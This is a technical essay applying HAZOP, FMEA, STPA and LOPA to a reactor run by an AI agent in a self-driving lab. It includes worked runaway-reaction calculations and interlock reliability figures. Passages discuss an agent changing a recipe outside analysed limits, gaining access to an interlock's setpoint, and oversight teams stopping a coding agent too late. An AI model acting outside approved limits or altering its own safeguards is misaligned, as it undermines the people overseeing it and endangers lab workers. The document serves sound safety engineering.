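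| Less temperature | Sensor reads too high, so the controller overcools the vessel | Reaction slows and B accumulates, then reacts quickly when the vessel warms | None | Block the feed below a minimum temperature, using a second sensor |
| Other than the intended reagent | Someone connects the wrong bottle | Unknown reaction, perhaps with gas or more heat | Label on the bottle | Scan the bottle before the feed starts; check which stocked reagents are dangerous with A |
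| More commands than intended (command path) | Network loses the pump's reply, so the software sends the dose again | Vessel receives twice the intended amount of B | Switch acts only after the mixture has heated up | Number the commands so that the pump's controller ignores repeats |

In the fourth row, the cold vessel is dangerous because B keeps entering it while the reaction that should consume B has almost stopped. This row is the easiest to overlook because a cold vessel seems safe. In the last row, the agent requested the right dose once, but the software between the agent and the pump delivered it twice. A team that examined only the agent's decisions, or only the pump, could miss this fault.

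### When the agent changes the intent

How bad a coolant failure would be depends on how much heat the reaction still has to release. The usual starting point is the adiabatic temperature rise, the number of degrees by which the mixture would warm if all of the reagent reacted and no heat escaped:

Δ*T* = *q* · *c* / *s*

Here *q* is the heat released per mole of B (150 kJ/mol in the example), *c* is the amount of B supplied per litre of mixture (1 mol/L), and *s* is the heat needed to warm one litre by one degree (1.8 kJ per litre per kelvin). The result is a rise of 83 K, or 83 degrees Celsius.

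Suppose the coolant stops just after the pump has delivered the whole dose, when half of it has not yet reacted. The unreacted half can warm the mixture by about 42 degrees, from 60 °C to 102 °C, which is well over the operating limit but below the 120 °C at which the mixture starts to decompose. A HAZOP team could reasonably decide that the laboratory can tolerate a coolant failure under this recipe, as long as the stirrer is working. Without stirring, almost none of B might have reacted, and the same calculation gives 143 °C.

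Now the agent raises the concentration to 1.5 mol/L, because a higher concentration often makes a reaction faster and may improve the yield. The adiabatic temperature rise becomes 125 K. The equipment and safeguards are unchanged, but if the coolant fails as before, with half the feed unreacted, the mixture reaches about 122 °C. The decomposition then starts and adds heat that the calculation leaves out.

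The agent has changed the intended concentration to 1.5 mol/L, so in HAZOP terms the concentration has not deviated. The team may well have discussed "more concentration" when it studied the original recipe, but probably as a mistake, such as someone preparing the stock solution too strong. A natural safeguard against that mistake is to check the solution against the recipe. Here that check passes because the solution matches the new recipe, and other checks that compare the experiment with its recipe cannot detect the change either.

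According to IEC, verifying the design intent is outside the scope of a HAZOP, although the study leader should make sure the intent is accurate before the team begins. This is normally sensible because engineers have already examined the intended process by other means, but they may not have examined an agent's new recipe.

Langerman describes an industrial accident with a similar change of plan. After small-scale tests of a reaction, chemists moved it to a 400-litre reactor and used a new catalyst, which produced much more heat than they had seen in the tests. The reactor detonated and destroyed the pilot plant. Inadequate cooling and venting also contributed, corrosion had made the cooling worse, and the operator did not understand what the rapid temperature rise meant. But using the new catalyst was a decision, which no instrument would have flagged as a fault.

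The standard deals with this by requiring that the completed study match the final design intent and recommending that somebody review it at regular intervals for changes. That works for a plant that makes the same product for years. *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 8 HAZOP Guidelines* (2023), from Australia's NSW Department of Planning, places the study at the final design stage, before construction begins. In a self-driving laboratory, the recipe may never be final. The mobile robot that searched for hydrogen catalysts in 2020 ran 688 experiments in eight days, and a half-day review of each would have taken 344 working days. Software can speed up parts of a HAZOP, and language models can now draft one, but people would still have to check hundreds of drafts.

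### Analysing an envelope in place of a recipe

Instead of analysing every recipe, a team can analyse an operating envelope, the whole set of conditions it is willing to approve, and let the agent choose freely inside it. If the envelope's upper limit is 1.2 mol/L, a request for 1.5 mol/L is a deviation, and software can refuse it.

HAZOP allows a design intent to cover a range of values. IEC's definition of design intent includes a "specified range of behaviour", and Gasparotto and colleagues gave their reaction node an intended temperature of 150 to 350 °C. Langerman recommends that laboratories record safe upper and lower limits for temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions, along with the consequences of exceeding them. The CCPS handbook's chapter *Operating Procedures and Conduct of Operations in the LAPP* calls for written instructions to include much the same information.

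Factories that make many products in the same equipment face a milder version of the problem. *A HAZOP Gap Query Approach for Hazard Assessment in Multi-Product Facilities* (2017) describes a way to avoid a full study for each product. A team first does a broad HAZOP of each unit that covers a range of chemicals and operations. For a new product, staff enter the planned chemicals, equipment and conditions into a template, and software searches the broad study for matching entries. People then check that the matches apply and review whatever the broad study did not cover.

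The main cost of an envelope is that it must be safe at its worst combination of settings, even if the agent rarely goes there. In the example, the mixture stays below 120 °C after a coolant failure only if the concentration stays below

*c* = *s* · (120 − *T*₀) / (*q* · *f*)

where *T*₀ is the temperature in °C when the coolant fails and *f* is the fraction of B that has not reacted. This gives the following limits:

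| Temperature when the coolant fails | Half of B unreacted | All of B unreacted |
|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 1.92 mol/L | 0.96 mol/L |
| 60 °C | 1.44 mol/L | 0.72 mol/L |
| 80 °C | 0.96 mol/L | 0.48 mol/L |

If the agent may use any temperature up to 80 °C, a single concentration limit for the whole envelope has to be below 0.96 mol/L, even assuming that half of B has always reacted. That excludes the original recipe of 1 mol/L at 60 °C, which the team had found acceptable. If the team can't assume that half of B has reacted, the limit falls to 0.48 mol/L. A real laboratory would set it lower, because decomposition has no sharp starting temperature and the measurements have errors. Simple limits that are safe across the whole envelope therefore rule out many safe experiments, perhaps including the one with the best yield.

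A laboratory can recover some of these experiments by letting the concentration limit depend on the temperature, but it then has to know how *f* changes too. A colder mixture starts further from 120 °C but reacts more slowly, so more of B may be unreacted when the coolant fails. In the table, the limit is 0.96 mol/L both for 40 °C with all of B unreacted and for 80 °C with half unreacted. Before the campaign starts, somebody would have to run experiments to measure how much of B accumulates at different temperatures and feed rates, even though the laboratory may have hoped the agent would explore this reaction.

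The work also grows quickly with the number of settings. Three settings, each with an upper and a lower limit, have eight extreme combinations, and ten settings have 1,024. Checking only the extremes may not be enough, because the worst case can lie between them. Gasparotto warns that even a small change in temperature or pressure can start unwanted side reactions.

An envelope is easiest to justify when a campaign varies the amounts and conditions of a reaction that chemists already understand. It gives little protection against a new reagent, because the limits in the table depend on the heat released by B, and a substitute could release twice as much heat or form a gas. If the example vessel's agent asked for an unlisted reagent, as GPT-5 did, the team would need at least a new interaction matrix, new heat data and a review of the affected HAZOP rows before anyone approved a wider envelope.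 If an agent proposes new reagents every day, the team has to repeat this work every day, and the envelope saves little time.

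## Component failures and unsafe commands: FMEA and STPA

HAZOP looks for departures from what a process should do. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each part of the equipment could fail, while system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) identifies when each command sent by people or software would be dangerous. STPA seems the natural method for agents, which affect a laboratory almost entirely through their commands, though published comparisons support it less clearly than its developers do.

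### Listing how parts can fail

An FMEA team divides the system into components and lists each one's purpose and the ways it could fail. For each failure mode, the team records the cause and traces the effect from the component up to the whole system. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a common way to rank the results. The team scores severity, probability of occurrence and detectability from 1 to 5, then multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125. The paper gives a 5 for detectability to failures that existing controls will very probably detect, which raises their priority. The table below follows the usual convention, which gives a 5 to the failures that are hardest to detect. The scores for the example vessel are invented.

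| Component | Failure mode | Effect on the vessel | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermocouple | Drifts until it reads 20 degrees low | Controller holds the mixture at 80 °C instead of 60 °C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 |
| Stirrer motor | Stops | B collects unmixed | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Dosing pump | Sticks on and ignores the stop command | Vessel receives too much B | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
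| Coolant pump | Stops | Heat no longer leaves through the jacket | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

The thermocouple ranks first because nothing looks wrong when it drifts. If it reads 20 °C low, the display shows 60 °C when the true temperature is 80 °C. If the switch that stops the pump at 80 °C uses the same thermocouple, it won't act until the true temperature reaches 100 °C.

FMEA is good at finding such faults, but it considers them one at a time. In the HAZOP, the team decided that it could tolerate a coolant failure because the mixture would reach only 102 °C with half of B unreacted. If the thermocouple has already drifted, however, the mixture is at 80 °C when the coolant fails and heats to about 122 °C, where it decomposes. Neither row of the FMEA table covers the two faults happening together.

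Multiplying the scores can also understate serious hazards. A rare, easily detected failure that could kill someone scores 5 × 1 × 1 = 5, while a nuisance that scores 2 on every scale gets 8. A laboratory should review every failure with a severity of 5, however low the product of its scores.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

FMEA lists the ways each component can fail, so it leaves out accidents in which every component works. The standard example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs were supposed to detect the landing so that the software could shut down the engines. Unfolding the legs also produced brief false signals. Engineers expected these signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres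 above the surface.

Slides published by INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, use the same case to distinguish reliability from safety. Some failures are harmless, and some dangerous situations, such as the robot arm meeting a closed glass door at the Hein Lab, involve no failure.

Something similar could happen to the example vessel. Before dosing B, the agent pauses the stirrer so that the robot arm can sample A without the paddle hitting the needle. The arm takes the sample but then has to wait over the vessel because the analyser is still busy with an earlier one. The agent sends the command to resume stirring, and the scheduler, the software that decides when each device acts, correctly holds it until the arm has moved away. The agent then sends the command to start dosing B. The pump doesn't get in the arm's way, so the scheduler passes this command on at once, and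 B flows into the unstirred vessel.

An FMEA would list "stirrer motor stops" and might recommend an alarm on the motor's fault signal. That alarm would not sound here, because the motor stopped on command and has no fault.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA treats accidents like this one as failures of control. Leveson and Thomas divide the method into four steps. The team defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out the scenarios that could cause them.

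A loss is anything that the people involved would find unacceptable, such as an injury, a wrecked vessel or a ruined campaign. A hazard in STPA has a narrower meaning than elsewhere in safety work. It is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings, and that the designers want to prevent. The chemical energy in the reagents doesn't qualify, because the experiment needs it. By the same reasoning, Leveson and Thomas do not count an aircraft being in flight as a hazard. The example vessel has at least three:

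- H-1: the vessel holds enough unreacted B to heat the mixture to 120 °C.
- H-2: the mixture is above 80 °C.
- H-3: the contents are outside the vessel.

The team inverts each hazard to get a constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that the vessel must never hold that much unreacted B. The team writes it without mentioning pumps, sensors or recipes, which leaves open how the laboratory will satisfy it.

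The control structure shows who commands what and what information comes back, with commands going down and feedback going up. In the example, the researcher is at the top, and the vessel and sampling arm are side by side at the bottom.

| Controller | Commands it sends down | Feedback it gets from below |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Objective, limits, approval, halt | Agent's summaries and alerts |
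| Agent | Recipe, start or stop dosing, pause or resume stirring, take a sample | Replies from the scheduler, temperature log, analysis results |
| Scheduler | Device commands in order, with the arm and the stirrer kept apart | "Done", "busy" or "error" from each device |
| Device controller | Pump speed, stirrer motor on or off, coolant flow | Temperature, volume pumped, motor faults |

Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the control structure is sometimes enough to reveal a flaw. Here, the device controller can switch the stirrer motor on and off, but no sensor measures whether the paddle is turning. The agent and the researcher, who are above the controller in the structure, can have no better information, so both have to infer whether the paddle is turning from the commands already sent.

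The drawing shows information but usually omits physical details, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread. It would not show a bottle of solvent beside a hot plate, so someone still has to walk round the laboratory to look for such hazards.

### Four ways to get one command wrong

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. For example, "start dosing B" is necessary in every experiment but dangerous only in some situations. The team considers four possibilities for each command. The table treats dosing as a command that lasts as long as the feed runs.

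| Kind | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Agent heats A but never starts the feed | A stays at 60 °C all night; the batch is lost, and people are in danger only if A is unstable when hot |
| Given when unsafe | Agent starts the feed while the stirrer is stopped, or at ten times the approved rate | B collects unmixed, or reacts faster than the jacket can remove the heat |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Feed starts before the mixture is warm, or so late that the cooling step begins while B is still flowing | Reaction is slow in the cold mixture, so B accumulates |
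| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Feed stops at half the dose, or runs past the full dose | Unreacted A goes into the waste bottle and meets B rinsed from the feed line, or the vessel holds more B than anyone analysed |

The waste bottle is easy to miss in an analysis of the vessel alone. It has no jacket or temperature sensor, and its cap may be tight. Even stopping the feed can be unsafe, because a later step may depend on all of A having reacted.

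Leveson and Thomas say the four kinds are provably complete, though a command with a number in it, such as a feed rate, also needs a check for values that are too high, too low or in the wrong direction. They require the context in each entry to describe the true state of the system, as in "agent starts dosing B while the stirrer is stopped". The wording "agent starts dosing B because it wrongly believes the stirrer is running" mixes the unsafe command with one of its causes, and the team might then stop looking for others. An existing safeguard is no reason to leave an entry out, because the safeguard may not work.

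Analysts ask the same four questions about people's commands. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an AI coding agent inside the company that develops it. The control structure has an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent, with the company's code at the bottom. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team shuts down the agent too late, after it has done harm. This can happen even if no component fails. The team may see the problem but lose time getting a decision, or the warning may sit in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues built their model from public documents about several companies, so it shows what could go wrong in a plausible arrangement but gives no evidence that it has.

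### Tracing the command to a false belief

In the last step, analysts ask why each unsafe command would occur. Leveson and Thomas assume that every controller has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the thing it controls. "Beliefs" here does not imply consciousness. In a brake controller, a belief might be a stored value for "aircraft has landed". A language-model agent has no comparable set of stored values. Its beliefs are whatever its instructions, earlier messages and tool results lead it to act on, which makes them harder to inspect.

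A process model can be wrong for four reasons, all of which could apply to the stirrer. The feedback may be false, for instance if a sensor counts the motor's turns after the paddle has come loose. It may also be correct but misunderstood, arrive late, or not be provided at all. The unnoticed vials in *PREVENT* would similarly mislead the software above the robot.

In the sampling arm scenario, the agent misunderstood correct feedback. When it sent the command to resume stirring, the scheduler returned "accepted", meaning that the command was in the queue. The agent took this to mean that the stirrer was running, and no other feedback showed whether it was. Leveson and Thomas describe this as a common flaw, in which a controller assumes that an earlier command has worked, especially when nothing reports whether it did.

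At the recipe's feed rate, unreacted B takes about 86 minutes to reach 0.72 mol/L, the HAZOP limit for a mixture at 60 °C. The temperature log looks normal until the arm moves away and the stirrer starts, when the mixture can heat itself to 120 °C.

Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for fast-moving coding agents. In this vessel, 30 minutes of unstirred feeding would add enough B to warm the mixture by 21 °C, just past its 80 °C operating limit. A delay that is tolerable here would be far too long with a faster feed.

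The team can now write a constraint for the agent's command, and software outside the agent can enforce it. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) derive such constraints for an agent that manages a calendar. They start with what users and other attendees value, turn those values into losses and then into requirements, and express the requirements as rules about the order of tool calls and the movement of data. One rule makes the agent email every attendee after it changes an event. They checked the rules by searching all sequences of actions up to a fixed length in a formal model. The search found ways for private information to leak without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings with the rules in place. They tested only a model and had not yet built the software that would intercept a real agent's calls.

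For the vessel, a rule about the order of commands, such as "resume stirring before dosing", would not be enough, because the agent did send the two commands in that order. The rule has to allow dosing only after a recent measurement shows the paddle turning, so the laboratory has to buy a sensor that can detect this.

### What each method finds

The following table compares the three methods on the example vessel. It assumes competent teams that have the same information.

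| Problem | FMEA | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump sticks on | Finds it directly | Finds it as "more feed" | Finds it as a stop command that the pump does not carry out |
| Thermocouple drifts | Finds it directly | Finds it if the team thinks of the sensor as a cause | Finds it as false feedback |
| Agent doses B while the stirrer waits for the arm | Misses it, because no part has failed | Finds "no stirring", but may list only mechanical causes | Finds the command and the false belief behind it |
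| Agent raises the concentration to 1.5 mol/L | Misses it | Misses it if the team accepts the new recipe as the intent | Finds it if the team tests the recipe against H-1 |
| Solvent stands beside a hot plate | Misses it, unless a leak is on the list | May find it when discussing leaks | Easily misses it, because the control structure does not show distance |

HAZOP does better on the third row than STPA's supporters might expect. By applying the guideword "before" to the feeding step, the team had already found that the feed could start before the stirrer. STPA mainly adds an explanation of how this could happen with every component working, which matters because a new motor would not prevent it.

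In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023), separate teams applied HAZOP and STPA to driverless vehicles that share port roads with trucks and pedestrians. The teams took about the same time and found mostly similar scenarios, many of them about late or wrongly ordered commands. The main difference was that analysts using HAZOP assume the intended behaviour is safe, while those using STPA can examine a system that is dangerous even when it works as designed. Carlucci and colleagues decided against HAZOP partly because it needs a clear design intent.

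Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a car's collision avoidance system, and each method found hazards that the other missed. Their diagram shows that both methods found 13 hazards, while STPA alone found nine and FMEA alone found eight. Their detailed table, however, matches 13 FMEA entries to 11 STPA hazards, which would leave 11 that only STPA found. STPA gave more detailed causes, particularly for communication errors. Neither method found any human errors, perhaps because the system involves little human input.

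These results are hard to reconcile with the handbook's claim that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost. Heikkilä and colleagues point out that the handbook gives no direct references for this claim. The comparison by Sulaman and colleagues, which includes eight hazards that only FMEA found, had appeared online about three months before the handbook. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) found that people using STPA were 12 percent more effective than people using FMEA but needed 22 minutes longer on average. A laboratory with time for two methods would probably gain more from combining STPA with FMEA or HAZOP than from doing one of them twice as thoroughly.

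### Effort, judgement and missing numbers

STPA can produce many entries even for a small system. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with 20 commands. Four kinds of unsafe control action for each command make 80 entries, and four kinds of scenario for each entry make 320 scenarios. The number of scenarios grows linearly in this example, at 16 per command, although the paper calls the growth potentially exponential. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), language models drafted the analyses and produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, which someone then has to read.

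One reply is to start with a coarse control structure and add detail only where it matters, as Leveson and Thomas recommend. A better reply for self-driving laboratories is that one analysis can cover many recipes, because an agent that tries hundreds of them may send the same few commands in each. The entry "agent starts dosing B while the stirrer is stopped" applies to every recipe. But the numbers behind H-1 change with the chemistry, and a new instrument or type of command needs a new analysis.

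STPA's results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same sources. They see this as normal for qualitative methods, which at least leave a record of the judgements for others to check. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to construct the scenarios, intended to help analysts who get stuck and to show reviewers the gaps. This should help with the last step, which Heikkilä and colleagues found less well defined in the handbook, but it can't do much about an incomplete control structure. An analyst who left the sampling arm out of the example's control structure would have had little chance of finding out why the stirrer was waiting.

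The most important practical objection to STPA is that it gives no frequencies. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately did not rank their findings, because without operating data any ranking would have looked more precise than it was. Leveson and Thomas go further and argue that probabilities suit random failures, while software and people do not fail randomly. Similarly, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) attributes few of the causes of the Texas City refinery explosion to random device failures, and most of those failures to poor maintenance procedures.

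This is a good reason to distrust a precise probability that an agent will misread "accepted", but a weaker reason to stop using probabilities for the rest of the vessel, since pumps, switches and thermocouples wear out at measurable rates. A laboratory that can afford either a paddle sensor or a second thermocouple, but not both, has to choose, and STPA doesn't estimate how many accidents each would prevent.

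## Counting safeguards: layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) gives a rough estimate of how often an accident will happen, which STPA does not. The analyst takes one kind of accident, starts with how often the event that could cause it occurs, and multiplies by the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it. A laboratory can compare the result with its own limit or with the frequency under another design. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) credits the method to a 1993 proposal by CCPS, the organization behind the laboratory handbook.

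### The formula and its inputs

Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, gives the calculation for a single initiating event, which amounts to:

*F* = *f* · *p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₙ

Here *F* is the number of accidents per year and *f* is the number of initiating events per year. Each *p* is a safeguard's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work on an occasion when it has to act (a demand).

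Most of the inputs come from the HAZOP. The British Standards Institution's *BS IEC 61511-3:2003* (2003), which a 2016 edition has replaced, treats each HAZOP cause as an initiating event and each existing safeguard as a candidate layer. The team multiplies the figures and compares the resulting frequency with the organization's limit for accidents of that severity. If the frequency is too high, the team should look for an inherently safer design before adding instruments. For the example vessel, this could mean diluting B until even a full unreacted dose could not heat the mixture from 80 °C to 120 °C. If that isn't practical, the team adds an automatic safeguard, whose required probability of failure is the limit divided by the calculated frequency.

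For human errors, the initiating frequency depends on how often people do the task. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, gives the example of a weekly task with a 0.01 chance of a particular error. That makes 52 × 0.01, or 0.52 initiating events a year, and the same arithmetic applies to experiments.

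### Which safeguards count

The main candidate in the example vessel is the switch that stops the dosing pump at 80 °C. It is an interlock, a device or circuit that blocks an action or forces a safe state when a set condition is met. To count as an independent protection layer under the British Standards Institution's guidance, it has to reduce the risk at least 100-fold, be available at least 90 percent of the time, and have four other characteristics:

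- Specific: it exists to prevent or limit one hazardous event, here a runaway.
- Independent: it shares nothing with the other layers that protect against that event.
- Dependable: people can count on it to work, after considering both random breakdowns and mistakes in its design.
- Auditable: people can test it regularly.

A weaker safeguard does not qualify, but the team still multiplies by its probability of failure. *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* has a shorter list: effectiveness, independence and auditability. It notes that teams often do not consider auditability until someone has to do the audit. Effectiveness needs its own check here because stopping the pump at 80 °C prevents decomposition only if the vessel then holds less than 0.48 moles of unreacted B per litre. The calculations below assume that the operating envelope guarantees this.

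The guidance also lists typical probabilities of failure on demand:

| Safeguard | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Ordinary control loop | 0.1 |
| Person responding to an alarm | 0.1 |
| Trained person, no stress | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| Person under stress | 0.5 to 1 |
| Vessel stronger than the highest possible pressure | 0.0001 or better, if well maintained |

*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* lists 0.01 for a control loop, ten times more favourable. That figure is hard to defend for ordinary equipment. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), which reproduces the 2003 text of IEC 61511-1, allows less than a tenfold risk reduction for a control system not built to a safety standard. A software check on a laboratory computer should get no more credit than that.

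The figure for alarms assumes that somebody can respond in time. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* divides the response into observing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning what to do and doing it. All four steps must be finished before the process passes the point of no return. If the agent doses B at ten times the intended rate, the whole two-hour dose enters the vessel in 12 minutes. A graduate student woken by an overnight alert may need longer than that to respond, so the alert should get no credit as a safeguard in this scenario.

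### Safety integrity levels

Engineers grade automatic safeguards by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The grades come from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and from IEC 61511, its version for the process industry. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, set out the two scales:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
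|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A safeguard exactly on a boundary gets the lower grade, so an interlock with a 0.01 probability of failing on demand is SIL 1. The grade covers everything from the sensor to the device that stops the pump, so an excellent relay does not help much if the thermocouple that feeds it is poor.

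A language model that reviews experiments is unlikely to qualify for a SIL soon. The draft third edition of IEC 61508-1, which BSI presents in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, sorts AI software into three classes. The draft applies to class I, and to class II with additional requirements. For class III, it applies SILs only to the hardware that runs the software. Large language models probably belong in class III, because no accepted set of methods can show that they are reliable enough. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

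### A hundred times as many experiments

Suppose a chemist runs 200 experiments a year in the example vessel, and the cooling or feeding goes wrong in one experiment in 1,000. A software check stops the feed when commands or readings leave the approved limits, but misses one dangerous situation in ten. The interlock fails one time in 100. An agent then takes over and runs 20,000 experiments a year with the same equipment and error rate. All these figures are assumptions.

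| Per year | Chemist | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 200 | 20,000 |
| Cooling or feeding errors | 0.2 | 20 |
| Errors that the software check misses | 0.02 | 2 |
| Accidents, after the interlock | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The expected interval between accidents falls from 5,000 years to 50. If the laboratory's limit is one accident in 1,000 years, the chemist's work is well within it, but the agent's accident frequency is 20 times the limit. Dividing the limit by the agent's frequency gives 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.05, so the laboratory would need a third safeguard, independent of the first two, that fails at most one time in 20.

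The risk of each experiment is still one in a million, so the agent's laboratory is arguably no more dangerous for the amount of science it does. That measure is fair for comparing two methods of getting the same results, but the risk to a person who works next door depends on the number of accidents in a year. The British Standards Institution likewise defines individual risk as the yearly risk to the most exposed person.

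Empty rooms offset some of the increase. LOPA lets the team multiply the accident rate by the chance that somebody is in the area, so if people are near the vessel a tenth of the time, 0.02 accidents a year become 0.002 a year with somebody present. But the British Standards Institution's guidance on a related method allows this credit only when demands arrive at random times, not when they tend to come during start-up or while people investigate a fault. In a self-driving laboratory, start-up and fault investigation are the main times when people enter.

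### When the interlock has to act often

The interlock faces one demand in 50 years under the chemist and two a year under the agent. The agent's rate puts the interlock in high-demand mode, which IEC 61511 defines as more than one demand a year. In that mode, the usual measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour instead of the probability of failure on demand.

The reason lies in where the probability comes from. Suppose the interlock breaks once in 50 years, and the fault stays hidden until somebody tests it at the end of the year. On average the fault lasts half a year, so the interlock is out of action for 0.02 × ½, or 1 percent of the time. That is its probability of failure on demand, 0.01. Multiplying by this figure works well when demands are rare. When they are frequent, a demand will probably arrive soon after the interlock breaks, and the resulting accident reveals the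 fault. The accident frequency then approaches the frequency with which the interlock breaks, and cannot go above it:

*F* = *λ* · [1 − (1 − e^(−*D*)) / *D*]

Here *λ* is the number of dangerous failures per year, *D* is the number of demands per year, and the expression in square brackets is the chance that a demand arrives between a failure and the next annual test. The formula assumes that demands arrive at random and that somebody repairs the interlock after an accident.

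| Demands per year | Accidents per year by simple multiplication | Accidents per year by the fuller formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.019 |

When the agent places two demands a year on the interlock, simple multiplication overstates the number of accidents by a factor of less than two, which is a small error for a LOPA. At 20 demands a year, it gives ten accidents for every interlock failure, which is impossible under these assumptions.

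The standards do not fully agree on such cases. The automation company Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that IEC 61508 uses failures per hour in high-demand mode. According to Lundteigen and colleagues, IEC 61511 permits either measure and gives no guidance on choosing between them. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), a set of corrections to IEC 61511, notes that the criteria for continuous operation, which use failures per hour, will normally be appropriate.

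The choice of measure can change what a laboratory has to buy. Lundteigen and colleagues worked through an example of an interlock on a gas flare, backed up by a mechanical safety device, with a limit of one accident in 10,000 years. As demands on the interlock rose from two to 20 a year, its required probability of failure fell from 0.005 to 0.0005, moving it from SIL 2 to SIL 3. Measured as a rate, the same limit allows the interlock about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, or SIL 1, however many demands there are. "SIL 2" on a data sheet therefore means little unless the buyer knows which measure the supplier used.

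At the agent's pace, the example vessel would need an interlock with only a few dangerous failures per 100 million hours to match the chemist's 0.0002 accidents a year. That failure rate corresponds to SIL 3, two grades above the existing interlock. Even a SIL 2 interlock needs different hardware in high-demand mode, where IEC 61511 requires it to keep working after any single hardware fault. In low-demand mode, one sensor and one cut-off may be enough.

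Alternatively, testing the existing interlock every three or four days would bring its probability of failure down to 0.0001. Lundteigen and colleagues found that their flare interlock needed between 3.6 and 36 tests a year, depending on demand, but doubted that the higher figures were realistic, since testing also wears out the equipment. They suggest giving some credit for each real demand that the interlock handles correctly. A laboratory interlock is easier to reach than a flare valve, and a robot could perhaps test it between experiments, though the test would have to check the whole path from sensor to pump.

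Demand on a safety system can also rise when the system itself hasn't changed. ProcessOnline's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* describes a plant where budget cuts had reduced the cleaning of a fuel-gas filter from quarterly to yearly. The filter clogged more often, and the heater shut down five times in five years. The shutdown system had not changed and staff tested it regularly, but it faced more demands than the original calculation assumed. A laboratory that replaces a chemist with an agent makes the same kind of change on a much larger scale.

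### When two layers share a cause

LOPA's multiplication is valid only if the safeguards are independent of each other and of the initiating event. If they aren't, Jahanian recommends fault tree analysis, which traces how combinations of failures, including shared ones, lead to an accident. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) reports that layers are often only "almost" independent. They may have separate equipment but rely on the same electricity or cooling water, or share one part of an instrument loop.

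Suppose the example vessel has a single thermocouple, which supplies readings to the agent, the software check and the interlock. Once in 20 years, it slips out of the liquid and reads close to room temperature. The controller responds by heating the mixture past 120 °C. The software check receives only the low reading, and the interlock's reading never reaches 80 °C, so neither stops the heating. A LOPA that treated both safeguards as independent would give 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.00005 accidents a year. The true rate is 0.05, a thousand times higher. A second thermocouple, connected only to the interlock, would reduce it to 0.0005.

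IEC 61511 generally prohibits this arrangement. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, a device may not be part of a safety function if its failure would create a demand on that function, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* recommends claiming no risk reduction for an alarm that shares a component with another layer, unless a more detailed analysis justifies the claim.

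Access to a safeguard's settings can also remove its independence. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text treats a safety function as adequately independent only if programming access to the other software cannot make the safety function fail dangerously. The interlock would not meet this condition if the agent could change its 80 °C setting, even if the agent never did so. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) similarly says that the control system and the safety system are no longer independent once the analyst counts security failures caused by deliberate attacks.

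Two separate thermocouples may still fail together if they come from the same faulty batch or if one technician calibrates both wrongly. Engineers usually model this with a beta factor, *β*, the share of each layer's failures that also disables the other layer. If each layer has a probability of failure *p*, the chance that both fail is roughly

*P* = *β* · *p* + [(1 − *β*) · *p*]²

For two layers with a probability of 0.01 each:

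| Shared failures (*β*) | Chance that both layers fail | Risk reduction from adding the extra layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 100 times |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 50 times |
| 5% | 0.0006 | 17 times |
| 10% | 0.0011 | 9 times |
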